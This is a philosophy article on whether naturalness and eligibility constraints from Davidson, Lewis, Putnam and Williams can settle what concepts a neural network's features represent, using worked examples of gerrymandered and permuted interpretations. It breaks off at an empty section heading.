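# Naturalness and eligibility constraints on interpreting the concepts of neural networks

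## Why does fitting a network's behaviour not settle what its concepts are?

Naturalness and eligibility constraints are rules for choosing between interpretations of a thinker when more than one fits the evidence. An interpretation pairs the thinker's words, beliefs and desires with the things and properties they are about. Philosophers proposed the constraints for human speakers, after several had argued that everything a speaker says and does is compatible with many interpretations that contradict one another. Neural networks now raise the same problem. Researchers who study the inside of a network often report that some part of it stands for dogs, or Paris, or happiness, and in doing so they choose one of many interpretations that the evidence allows.

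### Radical interpretation

Radical interpretation is the task of working out what a thinker believes, wants and means from facts that do not already mention meaning. W. V. Quine described an early version in 1960, which he called "radical translation", in which a linguist has only the behaviour of speakers to go on and knows nothing of their language. Donald Davidson, who gave radical interpretation its name in 1973, asked his interpreter to recover the speakers' beliefs as well as the meanings of their words. He argued in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) that the evidence must be available to someone who does not understand the language, so it cannot include detailed information about what the speakers believe. Yet what people say depends on both their beliefs and what their words mean. A woman who points at a distant dog and says "fox" may use "fox" for dogs, or she may have mistaken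 the animal.

Davidson's interpreter begins with the sentences that speakers hold true. This is a reasonable starting point because, as Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas point out in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, an interpreter can know that a speaker holds a sentence true without knowing which truth it expresses. To work out meanings from these sentences, the interpreter relies on charity, the rule that a good interpretation makes the thinker largely rational, or largely right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides charity into two principles, coherence and correspondence. Coherence requires that the speaker's beliefs hang together logically. Correspondence requires the interpreter to treat speakers as responding, mostly correctly, to surroundings that the interpreter can also see. If the woman says "fox" of nearly every dog, close up and in good light,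 charity favours interpreting her as meaning *dog*, because that makes her right almost every time. Philosophers call the match between an interpretation and such evidence the interpretation's fit.

Lewis (1974), in *Radical interpretation*, imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man named Karl, including the state of his brain, and must work out Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings. Davidson's interpreter sees only behaviour. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that only Lewis's version leaves room for evidence about inner mechanisms. Lewis used the imagined interpreter to ask how the physical facts about a person settle the facts about that person's mind, not to propose a method that anyone could carry out. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, conceded that he had stated the problem too individualistically,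 because Karl is a member of a kind and not a unique being.

### From Karl to a neural network

Chalmers adds a version of the project for AI systems, which he calls computational interpretation. The interpreter starts from the computational facts about a system and the relevant facts about its environment, and works out its propositional attitudes, which are attitudes such as belief or desire towards claims that can be true or false. For a neural network, the computational facts include its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history. Nobody has this sort of knowledge about a human brain, and Lewis said that interpreting Karl was not a real-life task. Interpreting a network comes close to being one, because researchers can have nearly complete knowledge of the algorithm and can run it again under whatever conditions they like.

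A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph coded as a list of numbers, into an output through a series of layers, each made up of units. In the simplest design, a unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The numbers that the units produce for a given input are called activations, and they change from one input to the next.

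A layer of 500 units produces 500 activations at a time, which researchers treat as a point in a 500-dimensional space. A direction in this space gives each unit a fixed weight. To measure how strongly an input activates a direction, researchers multiply each activation by its unit's weight and add the results. A feature is a pattern in the activations, often a direction, that researchers treat as standing for one concept. A probe is a small model trained to read a chosen piece of information from the activations. The usual probe is linear. It computes *w · a + b*, where *a* is the list of activations and the weights *w* and the number *b* are learned from labelled examples, and it answers "yes" when the total exceeds zero.

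Suppose engineers train an image classifier on animal photographs, and a researcher trains a probe on one of its middle layers. The probe finds a direction along which activation is high for photographs of dogs and low for photographs of anything else, and it sorts thousands of new photographs without a mistake. We can call activation along this direction the dog state. The researcher has learned something about the encoding, which is how the network's activations carry information. They know which layer and direction carry it, and that a linear readout is enough to recover it. The content of the dog state, which is what the information is about, is a separate question, and labelling the direction "dog" goes beyond describing the encoding to assigning a content.

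Chalmers finds two principles behind most theories of mental content. On an information principle, a state represents whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions, such as those of training. On a use principle, what a state represents depends on its effects. Probing relies on the information principle, while altering an activation and watching the output change relies on the use principle. Chalmers also notes a standing objection to probes, that correlations are easy to find, and describes interventions as a way to strengthen the case. In this example, the dog state passes both kinds of test: it correlates with dogs, and the network prints "dog" when a researcher turns the state up. But both results are compatible with the state having some content other than *dog*.

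### Gerrymandered rivals

The property of being either a dog or a fox seen at dusk is gerrymandered, meaning that its boundary is artificial. If no photograph in the training set or in the researcher's tests shows a fox at dusk, the dog state correlates with this property exactly as well as it does with being a dog, because the same photographs show an instance of each.

The model for such cases is the philosopher Nelson Goodman's predicate "grue". On one common definition, a thing is grue if it is green and someone has examined it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody has examined it before then. All the emeralds that people have examined so far are green, so they are also grue. The two descriptions differ only about emeralds that nobody examines before that date. Nearly everyone feels that "green" is the better description, but this judgement does not come from the observed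 emeralds, which fit both descriptions equally. In *Radical parochialism about reference*, Gamester and Williams (2021) deny that grue is a real, explanatory colour property, even though one can define it from colours that are.

Rivals of this sort are easy to generate. Suppose the classifier has not been tested on 20 kinds of scene, such as foxes at dusk or wolves in snow. A candidate content may include or exclude each kind, so 2²⁰ candidates, a little over a million, agree with every result so far. Testing one more kind rules out half of them, which is real progress, but anyone can produce more candidates by dividing scenes more finely.

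Suppose the researcher shows the classifier some photographs of foxes at dusk and the dog state comes on. The state might represent dogs and have misfired, or it might represent dogs-or-dusk-foxes and be correct. Charity, if it means making the system right as often as possible, favours the second, gerrymandered content. It will do the same for every later mistake, so the network can never be wrong about anything. A theory of content ought to allow for error, and Chalmers mentions the possibility of misrepresentation as a condition that an adequate theory has to meet. So the new photographs bear on the choice between readings, but what they show depends on a prior view about which of the network's responses are mistakes.

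### Permuted rivals

A permuted interpretation rearranges what words refer to without changing any sentence's truth conditions, the circumstances in which it would be true. Quine, Davidson and Putnam all used such interpretations in their arguments, and a very small language is enough to show how they work.

Suppose engineers extend the classifier so that it prints captions about two pets, Rex and Tom. The captions are built from the names "Rex" and "Tom", the predicate "is a dog", and the words "not" and "and". On the sensible interpretation, "Rex" refers to Rex, "Tom" refers to Tom, and "is a dog" is true of dogs. A sentence consisting of a name and the predicate is true if the predicate is true of whatever the name refers to.

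Now take a mapping *f* that swaps the two animals, so that *f*(Rex) = Tom and *f*(Tom) = Rex. The permuted interpretation applies *f* to the names and then makes a matching change to the predicate:

1. "Rex" refers to *f*(Rex), which is Tom.
2. "Tom" refers to *f*(Tom), which is Rex.
3. "Is a dog" is true of a thing *x* if *x* = *f*(*y*) for some dog *y*.

Under these clauses, "Rex" refers to Tom, so "Rex is a dog" is true if Tom is *f*(*y*) for some dog *y*. Since *f* sends only Rex to Tom, the sentence is true if Rex is a dog, which is also its truth condition on the sensible interpretation. Likewise, "Tom" refers to Rex, and *f* sends only Tom to Rex, so "Tom is a dog" is true if Tom is a dog. The following table covers all the possibilities for the two pets.

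| Which pets are dogs | "Is a dog" is true of (sensible) | "Is a dog" is true of (permuted) | "Rex is a dog", on both | "Tom is a dog", on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Rex and Tom | Rex and Tom | true | true |
| Only Rex | Rex | Tom | true | false |
| Only Tom | Tom | Rex | false | true |
| Neither | nothing | nothing | false | false |

When only one pet is a dog, the two interpretations disagree about what the predicate applies to and what each name refers to, but these disagreements cancel, so the interpretations agree on whether each simple sentence is true. They therefore also agree on longer sentences such as "Rex is a dog and not: Tom is a dog", whose truth depends only on whether their parts are true.

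The example need not use pets, or a swap between them. Gamester and Williams swap Boris Johnson with a toothbrush as referents and leave the truth conditions of "Boris Johnson is a Tory" unchanged. Williams (2012), in *Davidson on reference*, generalises this: for any name and any object, there is a one-to-one mapping that makes the name refer to that object while the predicates are reinterpreted to compensate. Suppose the mapping *f* changes a name's referent from *c* to *f*(*c*), and the new predicate undoes *f* before applying the old predicate *P*. Then the new sentence is true just when *P* holds of *f*⁻¹(*f*(*c*)), which is *c*.

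*The Inscrutability of Reference* (Williams 2005) extends the result to languages with "all" and "some", and then to languages with tense, possibility and words like "I" and "now". It also shows that an interpreter can shuffle referents differently in different contexts, so that a name refers to different things from one moment to the next while each sentence keeps its truth conditions.

Gamester and Williams argue that the difficulty arises for thought as well as for spoken language, provided thoughts have parts that combine as names and predicates do. Some networks appear to have such parts. Chalmers describes experiments in which Feng and colleagues extracted representations of a person and a country from a language model's activations, along with the link that binds them into the claim that Greg lives in Italy. A permuted interpretation would have the "Greg" component stand for someone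 else and reinterpret "lives in" so that the whole claim is true in the same circumstances.

Williams examines some of the possible ways out in *Davidson on reference*. In his example, the mapping transfers the name of a woman, Asa, to Beth. If Asa exists and Beth does not, the permuted truth condition for "Asa runs" fails even if Asa is running, so it differs from the original condition. This difference disappears if the mapping sends Asa to a number instead, since numbers, on the usual view, exist in all circumstances.

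A stricter interpreter might demand a theory from which "'Asa runs' is true if and only if Asa runs" follows clause by clause, without using *f*. The permuted theory does not meet this demand, but Williams replies that the same problem arises at an earlier stage. Speakers hold "Asa runs" true when Asa runs, and they also hold it true when there is an *x* such that *f*(*x*) = *f*(Asa) and *x* runs. Since their behaviour conforms to both regularities, the interpreter has to decide which one to start from.

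Another objection is that when the classifier prints "Rex", the light reaching the camera comes from Rex and not from Tom. That is true, and some philosophers make a causal link of this kind a condition on reference, which adds a requirement beyond fit with the circumstances in which sentences are true. Davidson added no such requirement. He accepted that there is no fact of the matter about what a word refers to, and held that reference is a device for working out the truth conditions of sentences.

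### Putnam's model-theoretic argument

The permutation argument starts from a sensible interpretation and reassigns what its words refer to. In Putnam's version, "cat" comes to stand for cherries and "mat" for trees, yet "A cat is on a mat" keeps its truth value in every possible world. Putnam also gave a more general argument that needs only a collection of sentences, not a sensible interpretation, to start from. It uses model theory, the branch of logic that studies how sentences can be true under different assignments of objects to words. An assignment that makes every sentence in a theory true is called a model of the theory.

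Imagine an ideal theory, one that passes every observational and theoretical test anyone could conceive of. Suppose that it contains no contradiction, that one can write it in first-order logic (the logic of names, predicates, "all" and "some"), that the world contains infinitely many things, and that this is part of the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Model-Theoretic Argument and the Completeness Theorem* sets out the reasoning, which runs as follows:

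1. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a theory of this kind has a model. The objects in that model may be anything, numbers for example.
2. By the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, a theory with an infinite model has models of every infinite size, so this one has a model with exactly as many objects as the world.
3. Pair the objects of that model one to one with the objects in the world, and let each word stand for the real things that now correspond to its old referents.
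4. Every sentence of the theory is true on the resulting interpretation.

None of the steps depends on what anybody meant by "dog". Anyone who thinks the interpretation in step 4 is wrong has to explain what it lacks, since it makes all the observation sentences and all the rest of the theory true.

Putnam (1980) showed in *Models and Reality* that unintended models survive even if the interpreter has the correct value of every measurable quantity at every point of space and time with rational coordinates, which is infinitely more than anyone could collect. Facts about what people would have observed under other conditions do not rule out unintended models either, because sentences about what would have happened can be reinterpreted too.

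Putnam aimed the argument at metaphysical realism, the view that the world is as it is independently of how anyone takes it to be, and most of his critics think it fails. Lewis and Michael Devitt objected that making a *description* of a constraint come out true is different from meeting the constraint. If reference requires a causal link, an interpretation without the link is wrong, even if it gives the words "causal link" a meaning on which they are true of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* (2001), the consensus appears to favour this reply, though later defenders of Putnam have tried to answer it. Putnam himself eventually gave up the argument, according to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism*. However, anyone who makes this reply accepts that something besides the truth of sentences constrains reference,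 and the reply leaves open what that is.

Gerrymandered and permuted rivals differ in whether photographs can provide evidence against them. *Dog* and *dog, or fox seen at dusk* give different truth conditions to the caption "That is a dog", so a photograph taken at dusk can count for one and against the other. A permuted interpretation gives the caption the same truth conditions as the sensible interpretation for every actual or possible photograph, so more photographs could not help us choose between them.

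### What a feature label picks out

A researcher who reports that a direction "means dog" has thus described an encoding, on good evidence, and has also chosen *dog* over many other candidates, usually without mentioning the choice.

The two kinds of rival differ in their practical consequences. Suppose a gamekeeper uses the classifier to decide when to open a gate for his dogs. If he reads the label as *dog*, he expects the gate to stay shut when a fox comes by in the evening. If the state in fact tracks dogs and dusk foxes, the gate will open and he will lose his pheasants. Chalmers gives graver examples from AI safety, where people want to know what a system takes to be the case and what it is aiming at, and getting these contents wrong means wrongly predicting what the system will do. Permuted rivals do not threaten predictions in this way, so an engineer who cares only about when the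 gate opens can ignore them. Davidson similarly thought that a theory of reference has no job beyond getting the truth conditions of sentences right.

Gamester and Williams think this is too relaxed. Even someone who is sure that "Boris Johnson" refers to Boris Johnson, they argue, has to explain why that relation matters more than the permuted one if both explain equally well what people say. They find it incredible that nothing favours the ordinary relation, and conclude that anyone who shares that reaction must use reference to explain more than how truth conditions are derived. Likewise, the claim that a direction in a network is about dogs, and not just that the label is useful, needs support beyond the network's record of right answers.

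Preferring simpler interpretations does little on its own to settle what a network's concepts are. "Is a dog" seems simpler than "is *f* of some dog", and *dog* simpler than *dog, or fox seen at dusk*, but the apparent difference depends on the vocabulary used. In *Davidson on reference*, Williams introduces a name, "Fasa", for whatever *f* sends Asa to, and a one-word predicate, "fruns", for the permuted counterpart of "runs". Under the permuted theory, "Asa" then refers to Fasa, and a name followed by "runs" is true if its referent fruns. Stated this way, the permuted theory is as short as the sensible one. Simplicity decides between the two only if some vocabulary is the right one to measure it in. Lewis proposed that the world supplies this vocabulary, because some properties are more natural than others.

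## How does Lewis's naturalness constraint choose between interpretations?

Lewis's proposal deals with coined words such as "fruns" by measuring the length of every interpretation in one vocabulary, which has words only for properties that mark real similarities between things. In that vocabulary, the definition of "fruns" has to describe both running and the mapping *f*. An interpretation that is longer in this vocabulary is a worse candidate, even if coined words would make it shorter.

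### Perfectly natural properties

For Lewis, a property is any class of possible things, including one whose only members are Rex, the Eiffel Tower and a particular teapot. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, Lewis (1983) concluded that any two things share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many more, whether they are duplicates or completely unlike. So the number of properties that things share cannot explain why two dogs are more alike than a dog and a teapot.

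Lewis thought that a small minority of properties are natural. Sharing a natural property makes things resemble one another, and natural properties are also the ones relevant to what things can cause. He took the idea from the philosopher David Armstrong, who believed in universals, entities that are wholly present in each of the things that have them. Lewis stayed neutral about universals. One could instead take it as a basic fact that some classes are natural, or define natural classes in terms of resemblance between things. The constraint on interpretation works the same way whichever of these views is right.

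The perfectly natural properties are the most basic ones, and Lewis looked to fundamental physics for them. In *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), he lists mass, charge, and the colour and flavour of quarks. As Williams explains in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* (2011), Lewis treated physics as our best guide to the natural properties of the actual world, not as a definition of naturalness, because he thought that in some possible worlds the perfectly natural properties include non-physical ones.

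Hardly any of our words stand for perfectly natural properties such as quark colour, so a rule that allowed only perfectly natural referents would leave nearly all words, including "cat" and "stone", without any. G. H. Merrill had suggested an all-or-nothing division between eligible and ineligible referents as a reply that Putnam's opponents could make. Lewis adopted the reply but replaced the division with a scale. He ranked the class of silver things above the class of metal things, followed by green things and then grue things. Even grue things rank far above the countless classes with no pattern at all.

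### The length of a definition

The scale comes from definitions. Lewis wrote that less natural properties connect to the perfectly natural ones by "chains of definability", which are long for cats and puddles and far longer for utterly miscellaneous classes. Williams spells this out as a procedure:

1. Set up a canonical language. It contains logical words such as "and", "not", "every" and "is identical to", and its only other words are predicates for perfectly natural properties.
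2. Count a formula of this language as a definition of a property if, necessarily, the formula is true of exactly the things that have the property.
3. Take the length of the property's shortest definition as its degree of naturalness. A higher number means a less natural property.

Length can be measured in several ways, and Williams suggests a toy measure that counts connectives. If having a mass of one kilogram and having positive charge are both perfectly natural, each has length 0. Having both has length 1, since one "and" joins the two predicates. This measure makes the logical words as natural as anything can be, although Lewis never listed them among the natural properties. The philosopher Theodore Sider has proposed extending naturalness to logical words, so that every word of the canonical language stands for something natural.

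Nobody can write out the definition of *dog* in the language of physics, but the idea is clear enough to apply. Suppose that the shortest definitions of *dog*, *fox* and *seen at dusk* have lengths *d*, *e* and *s*. Joining them gives a definition of *dog, or fox seen at dusk* with length *d* + *e* + *s* + 2, where the 2 counts the "or" and the "and". This is an upper bound, because a shorter definition might state only once what dogs and foxes have in common. Lewis's proposal requires the shortest definition of this gerrymandered property to be longer than *d*, which is plausible. The shortest definition of "is *f* of some dog" is also plausibly longer than *d*, because it has to specify what *f* maps each thing to.

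### Ranking whole interpretations

An interpretation assigns contents to many words at once, so an interpreter has to rank whole assignments. Lewis said that, other things being equal, the best one maximises the eligibility of referents overall, but he gave no formula. Williams proposes adding up the lengths for every item in the vocabulary and counting the interpretation with the lowest total as the most eligible.

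A sum requires numbers, so a ranking of properties from more to less natural would not be enough. Williams shows this with a language that has only three predicates, "rock", "tree" and "human", and three candidate interpretations of them. The lengths below are invented to fit his example.

| | Interpretation A | Interpretation B | Interpretation C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "rock" | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| "tree" | 6 | 2 | 3 |
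| "human" | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 11 | 9 | 10 |

If we knew only which content was more natural for each word, a word-by-word vote would not choose an interpretation. A does better than B on two of the three words, B does better than C on two, and C does better than A on two. Adding up the lengths of the definitions favours B, so the choice depends on those lengths and not just on their order.

### The same simplicity as in laws of nature

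Williams argues that eligibility comes from Lewis's account of simplicity, which Lewis also uses in his theory of the laws of nature. If so, eligibility is not just an extra condition he added to rule out unwanted interpretations.

Lewis held that the laws of nature are the regularities that belong to the system of truths about the world that best balances simplicity and informativeness. An almanac that lists every fact is informative but not simple, while a system containing only truths of logic is simple but tells us nothing about the world.

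In *New Work*, Lewis noticed that any system *S*, however complicated, can be restated as a single short axiom. If a predicate *F* is true of all things in worlds where *S* holds and of nothing in any other world, then "everything is *F*" has the same content as *S*. Since any amount of information could be stated this briefly, the best system would contain every truth, and every regularity would count as a law. Lewis prevented this by requiring that the basic vocabulary of the axioms refer only to perfectly natural properties. The same requirement rules out "fruns", which relies on the same kind of trick.

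Williams connects eligibility to the simplicity of theories. In 1975, before he had a theory of natural properties, Lewis already thought that the right grammar for a population is the best one by our ordinary standards for theories. But he worried that this made facts about the meanings of words no more objective than those standards. Once he had an objective measure of simplicity, he could apply it here too. Suppose we write a theory of a language's meanings in the canonical language, with one axiom for each word. Apart from a constant, the complexity of each axiom is the length of the definition of what the word stands for. The complexity of the whole theory is the sum of these, which is the same sum that measures eligibility.

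On this reading, words refer to whatever the best theory of meaning assigns to them, and a theory that uses natural properties is simpler, so those properties need no force of their own to attract words. Williams (2010), in *Reference magnetism and the reduction of reference*, asks why being fundamental should make a property easier to refer to when speakers such as the ancient Romans had no idea which properties are fundamental. This reading partly answers that question. It also explains why linguists are right to prefer simple theories, since simplicity is part of what makes a theory of meaning correct. Williams credits Paul Boghossian with the caveat that this reassures the linguist more than the speaker, because people do not ordinarily find out what their own words mean by comparing theories.

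### The trade-off with fit

Eligibility alone would give absurd results, because an interpretation could make every word stand for something very natural and have nothing to do with what anybody says. Lewis therefore judges interpretations on both eligibility and fit with usage. He requires an interpretation to satisfy the constraint itself, so reinterpreting the word "eligible" cannot make a bad interpretation acceptable.

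The simplest way to put the trade-off into numbers is to give each interpretation a cost:

cost = *L* + *w* × *M*

Each interpretation has a score of *L* + *wM*, where *L* is the total length of its definitions, *M* is the number of cases in which it fails to fit the evidence, and *w* is the penalty for each miss. The constraint selects the interpretation with the lowest score.

Suppose the ordinary interpretation of a small caption language has a total length of 12 and a permuted one has a total length of 30. Both fit the evidence fully, so their scores are 12 and 30, and the ordinary one wins because its score is lower. The size of *w* and the amount of evidence make no difference, because the two interpretations give every sentence the same truth conditions and so will always have the same number of misses.

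A gerrymandered interpretation can fit a network's outputs better than the ordinary one. Suppose the network captions 100 photographs, and in 3 of them it prints "That is a dog" of a fox at dusk. The ordinary interpretation has a length of 12 and counts these captions as mistakes, each with a penalty of *w*, so its total is 12 + 3*w*. A rival on which "dog" stands for dogs and dusk foxes has a length of 30 and no mistakes, so its total is 30. The lower total wins, so the ordinary interpretation wins only if *w* is below 6. If *w* is 2, its total is 18 and it wins. If *w* is 10, its total is 42, so the rival wins and we would have to say that the network was never wrong and that its word "dog" covers some foxes.

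Lewis gives no value for *w*. He wrote that the terms of trade are vague, and he accepted that some indeterminacy of reference would result. If every value of *w* between 4 and 8 is equally good, there is no fact about whether "dog" in these captions means *dog* or its rival.

Even the threshold of 6 depends on how length is measured and how misses are counted. Lewis left both choices open, and a value for *w* means nothing until they are fixed. With 1,000 photographs and the same error rate, the ordinary interpretation has 30 misses and wins only if *w* is below 0.6. More testing would then steadily favour the gerrymandered rival, unless the penalty applies to the proportion of misses instead of their number. A measure of length that doubled every total would also double the threshold.

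Lewis still had good reason to want a trade-off between fit and naturalness. Philosophers use "grue" to mean *grue*. A philosopher who defines the word and then applies it to blue things after the date in the definition would be repeatedly wrong if it meant *green*, so the better fit of *grue* outweighs its being less natural. Lewis made the same point by referring to an object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in a sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe, even though that object is a poor candidate for reference.

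Lewis also expected some interpretations to remain tied. In an example of Quine's, a linguist hears speakers use a word whenever a rabbit appears, and cannot tell whether it stands for rabbits, attached parts of rabbits or brief stages in their lives. Lewis thought the parts and stages were at most slightly less eligible than rabbits.

### Newton's "mass"

If naturalness can break ties, some properties should act as reference magnets. Williams defines the term without assuming Lewis's theory. Suppose that two interpretations differ only in whether a word refers to *a* or *b*, and that they account for the word's use equally well. If the word refers to *a*, and similar ties always break the same way, then *a* is a reference magnet. Lewis's theory explains this by holding that *a* is more natural than *b*.

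Newton's word "mass" is a historical test of the constraint. Physics now distinguishes two quantities that Newton did not. A body's rest mass is the same for every observer. Its relativistic mass is its rest mass plus the mass equivalent of its kinetic energy, so it increases with speed. At 30 kilometres a second, roughly the speed of the Earth around the Sun, the two differ by about five parts in a billion, which nobody in Newton's time could have detected. Newton's principles do not settle which quantity he meant either. He held that momentum is mass times velocity, which is true of relativistic mass, but he also assumed that a body's mass does not depend on who measures it, which is true of rest mass.

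The philosopher Hartry Field concluded in 1973 that it was indeterminate whether Newton's word "mass" referred to rest mass or relativistic mass. Williams points out that we nonetheless say that Newton had a theory of mass, and physicists today generally use "mass" on its own for rest mass. If we are right to talk in this way, Newton was referring to rest mass all along, and something must have settled the reference. Lewis's constraint could do this. If rest mass is perfectly natural, its definition has length 0, while relativistic mass needs a definition that also involves motion.

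The case supports Lewis less than it appears to. As Williams notes, a philosopher who thinks that causal links fix reference could also predict that Newton meant rest mass, if rest mass plays a causal role and the other quantity does not. Lewis himself cited Field's example to illustrate moderate indeterminacy, in which a word refers equally to two candidates. But he was discussing how descriptions give new words their reference and had not yet introduced eligibility, so the remark does not show how he would have judged the case with eligibility taken into account.

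Another case from the same episode in physics supports giving naturalness more weight. Before Einstein, people believed that events simultaneous for one observer are simultaneous for everyone. We could look for some contrived relation that makes most of what they said true, but Williams observes that we prefer to say they were talking about simultaneity and had a false belief about it. This interpretation is more natural but fits worse, so anyone who accepts it has to keep *w* fairly low.

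### Grammar and belief

These examples concern words, but Lewis thought that mental content comes before word meaning, and naturalness plays a different role in each.

In Lewis's theory of language, as Schwarz (2006) summarises it in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, conventions govern whole sentences. English speakers try to utter "it's raining" only when it is raining, and they know this about one another. No convention links the word "London" to London. A grammar, in Lewis's sense, assigns values to words that yield the right truth conditions for sentences. Permuted grammars do this as well as sensible ones, so a theorist who wants to single out one grammar can choose the one with the most natural values. Williams's sum of definition lengths is one way to make this choice.

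But conventions themselves consist partly of beliefs and desires, so an interpreter has to work out what speakers think before asking what their words mean. In the last pages of *New Work*, Lewis begins with principles of fit. If round things in front of the eyes typically cause a certain state, that state is a good candidate for the experience of seeing something round. A person's actions should also tend to satisfy their desires if their beliefs are true. Lewis then argues that these principles leave the contents of beliefs and desires radically indeterminate.

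Schwarz illustrates the difficulty with a woman called Mary, who orders mushroom soup. When nobody is looking, the soup might stay soup or turn into a kangaroo, and her evidence is the same either way. On the ordinary interpretation, she is 99 per cent sure that it stays soup, and she values that outcome at 10 and the kangaroo outcome at −5. The expected value of ordering is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−5) = 9.85. A perverse interpretation swaps the probabilities and the values, so that she is 99 per cent sure the soup will turn into a kangaroo and values that outcome at 10. The expected value is still 9.85, so both interpretations explain her order equally well.

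The same method works for all her other actions. Let *f* be a one-to-one mapping that pairs each possible world with one in which Mary has the same evidence and behaves in the same way. If *C* gives the probability she assigns to each world and *V* gives the value, the new assignments are *C*′(*f*(*w*)) = *C*(*w*) and *V*′(*f*(*w*)) = *V*(*w*). Since *f* never changes what Mary does, it maps the worlds in which she performs a given action onto one another. The action's expected value stays the same because it is a sum of the same terms in a different order. *Against Magnetism* (2013), the published version of Schwarz's 2006 draft, adds that the argument depends on Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which a person's preferences do not determine a unique set of beliefs and desires.

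Lewis chose between interpretations by charity, a rule that people have the attitudes that would be reasonable for someone who had lived their life. This rule includes a presumption in favor of natural properties, so that people believe things to be green and not grue, and it should likewise include a presumption that Mary expects her soup to stay soup. An interpretation on which Mary has a basic desire for a saucer of mud is bad because it violates a different presumption, that other people's basic desires are roughly like ours. Naturalness doesn't count against it, since mud is no less natural than soup, as Schwarz remarks.

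The part of Lewis's theory about belief and desire applies to a network's internal concepts. The classifier's dog state is not a word in a public language with conventions for its use, so there is no grammar to choose. The captions are different, because their readers have conventions for English words.

Applying the constraint to neural networks is not straightforward. A classifier has no obvious desires, so an interpreter cannot use its choices as evidence as Lewis used Karl's. More seriously, Lewis did not assume that the brain contains anything like words. Schwarz points out that Lewis assigned contents to entire brain states, whereas a researcher who labels a direction "dog" assigns a content to one component. To extend the constraint to single features, we would have to treat them as the words of an inner language and add up the lengths of their definitions, as Williams does for a spoken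 language. This goes beyond what Lewis proposed and makes sense only for networks whose features combine as words do.

### What did Lewis hold?

Philosophers dispute whether Lewis meant naturalness to constrain the meanings of words directly. On the usual reading, a predicate means the most natural property that roughly fits its use. Weatherson, in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, calls this the orthodox interpretation and finds it in work by Sider, Robert Stalnaker and Williams, and in an earlier paper of his own. Plenty of passages in Lewis support it. He wrote that reference consists partly in what we do and partly in the eligibility of the referent, and that correct interpretations best balance eligibility against making our theories true.

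Both remarks come from Lewis's replies to Putnam, where he attached the constraint to what he called global descriptivism, the theory that all our words together mean whatever makes our total theory true. Stalnaker (2004), in *Lewis on Intentionality*, takes this to be Lewis's own account of how thoughts have content, and finds that it fits poorly with Lewis's refusal to explain thought in terms of language. Sider (2024), in *Crash Course on Naturalness*, still presents naturalness as a requirement on correct assignments of meaning to predicates, but says in a note that Lewis did not accept global descriptivism and used it only as a simple illustration.

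Schwarz goes further and denies that Lewis held the orthodox view in any form. Near the start of *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis warns that he is discussing language on Putnam's terms and that it would be better to start with attitudes. He had largely completed his theories of language and mind before he came to believe in natural properties around 1983, and his 1986 summary of his philosophy of language does not mention them. He also sometimes defended views he did not hold, and once published a criticism of his own work under a pseudonym.

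Schwarz also thinks that the orthodox view clashes with a theory based on conventions. Suppose someone introduces the word "poiu" for anything that is either the number 7 or a member of the Bush administration. If naturalness directly affected what words mean, "poiu" might mean only members of the administration, because that is a much more natural class, and nobody who used the word would know. Schwarz argues that if speakers all intend to use a word in a certain way and expect this of one another, it cannot mean something else without their knowing. He allows naturalness a small role in fixing the contents of thoughts, and another in settling the meanings of sentences too long for anyone to use. He suspects Lewis could have dropped both roles without much loss.

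The question remains open. Two critics have argued from Lewis's letters that he did hold global descriptivism together with the naturalness constraint. In a reply, *Lewis on magnetism*, Schwarz points out that Putnam's paradox concerns the truth of whole sentences, so the theory must explain more than how the parts of sentences get their meanings.

Weatherson takes a position between these, on which naturalness affects meaning only indirectly. Naturalness affects what it is reasonable to believe, and charity requires us to interpret people as reasonable, so naturalness affects which beliefs and desires they have. Those beliefs and desires in turn fix which conventions people follow and what their sentences mean. This is close to what Lewis says about green and grue in the final pages of *New Work*, and it explains why he introduces natural properties there while discussing charity. The text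 therefore seems to support Weatherson's reading better than the orthodox one.

Weatherson illustrates the steps with a woman who has seen many green emeralds and says "All emeralds are green". On a deviant interpretation, "green" means *grue*. To speak truthfully on that interpretation, she would have to believe that emeralds nobody has yet examined are blue, and nothing she has seen makes this reasonable. A hearer who trusted her would form an equally strange belief. Under the principle of charity, we should not attribute such beliefs without need, so neither of them is speaking the deviant language. The argument does not compare the naturalness of two candidate meanings for a word.

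Lewis's constraint may rely on a different kind of naturalness from the kind found in physics. Weatherson distinguishes properties that are natural for metaphysics, which make things objectively similar and appear in laws, from properties that are natural for learning, which we may reasonably generalise from observed cases. Colours are easy to generalise about but matter little to fundamental physics. Being an electron is highly natural in the metaphysical sense, yet someone who did not know this would not be justified in concluding from one electron's mass that the others have the same mass. Lewis did not draw this distinction, but Weatherson argues that only naturalness for learning can play the role that Lewis needed in a theory of content.

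He still regards "use plus naturalness" as a good rule of thumb for questions such as what "green" means in a language we mostly understand. There we already know which things speakers apply the word to, and the most natural property that covers them is usually the right answer. The rule becomes unreliable when an interpreter starts from nothing, because describing how people use a sentence already involves describing what they believe and want.

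To interpret the dog state on the orthodox reading, we ask whether *dog* has a shorter definition in the language of physics than *dog, or fox seen at dusk*. On Weatherson's reading, we ask which of the two a system with this training could reasonably generalise to. He mentions that what counts as reasonable may depend on how humans actually generalise. If it does, an interpreter has to decide whether to judge a network by human habits of generalising or by its own.

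## Does naturalness pick out the everyday contents we expect?

The orthodox reading assumes that everyday properties such as *dog* have definitions in the language of physics. Some philosophers doubt this. Others argue that even if the definitions exist, the constraint would sometimes select contents nobody would recognise.

### Definitions of shoes and dogs

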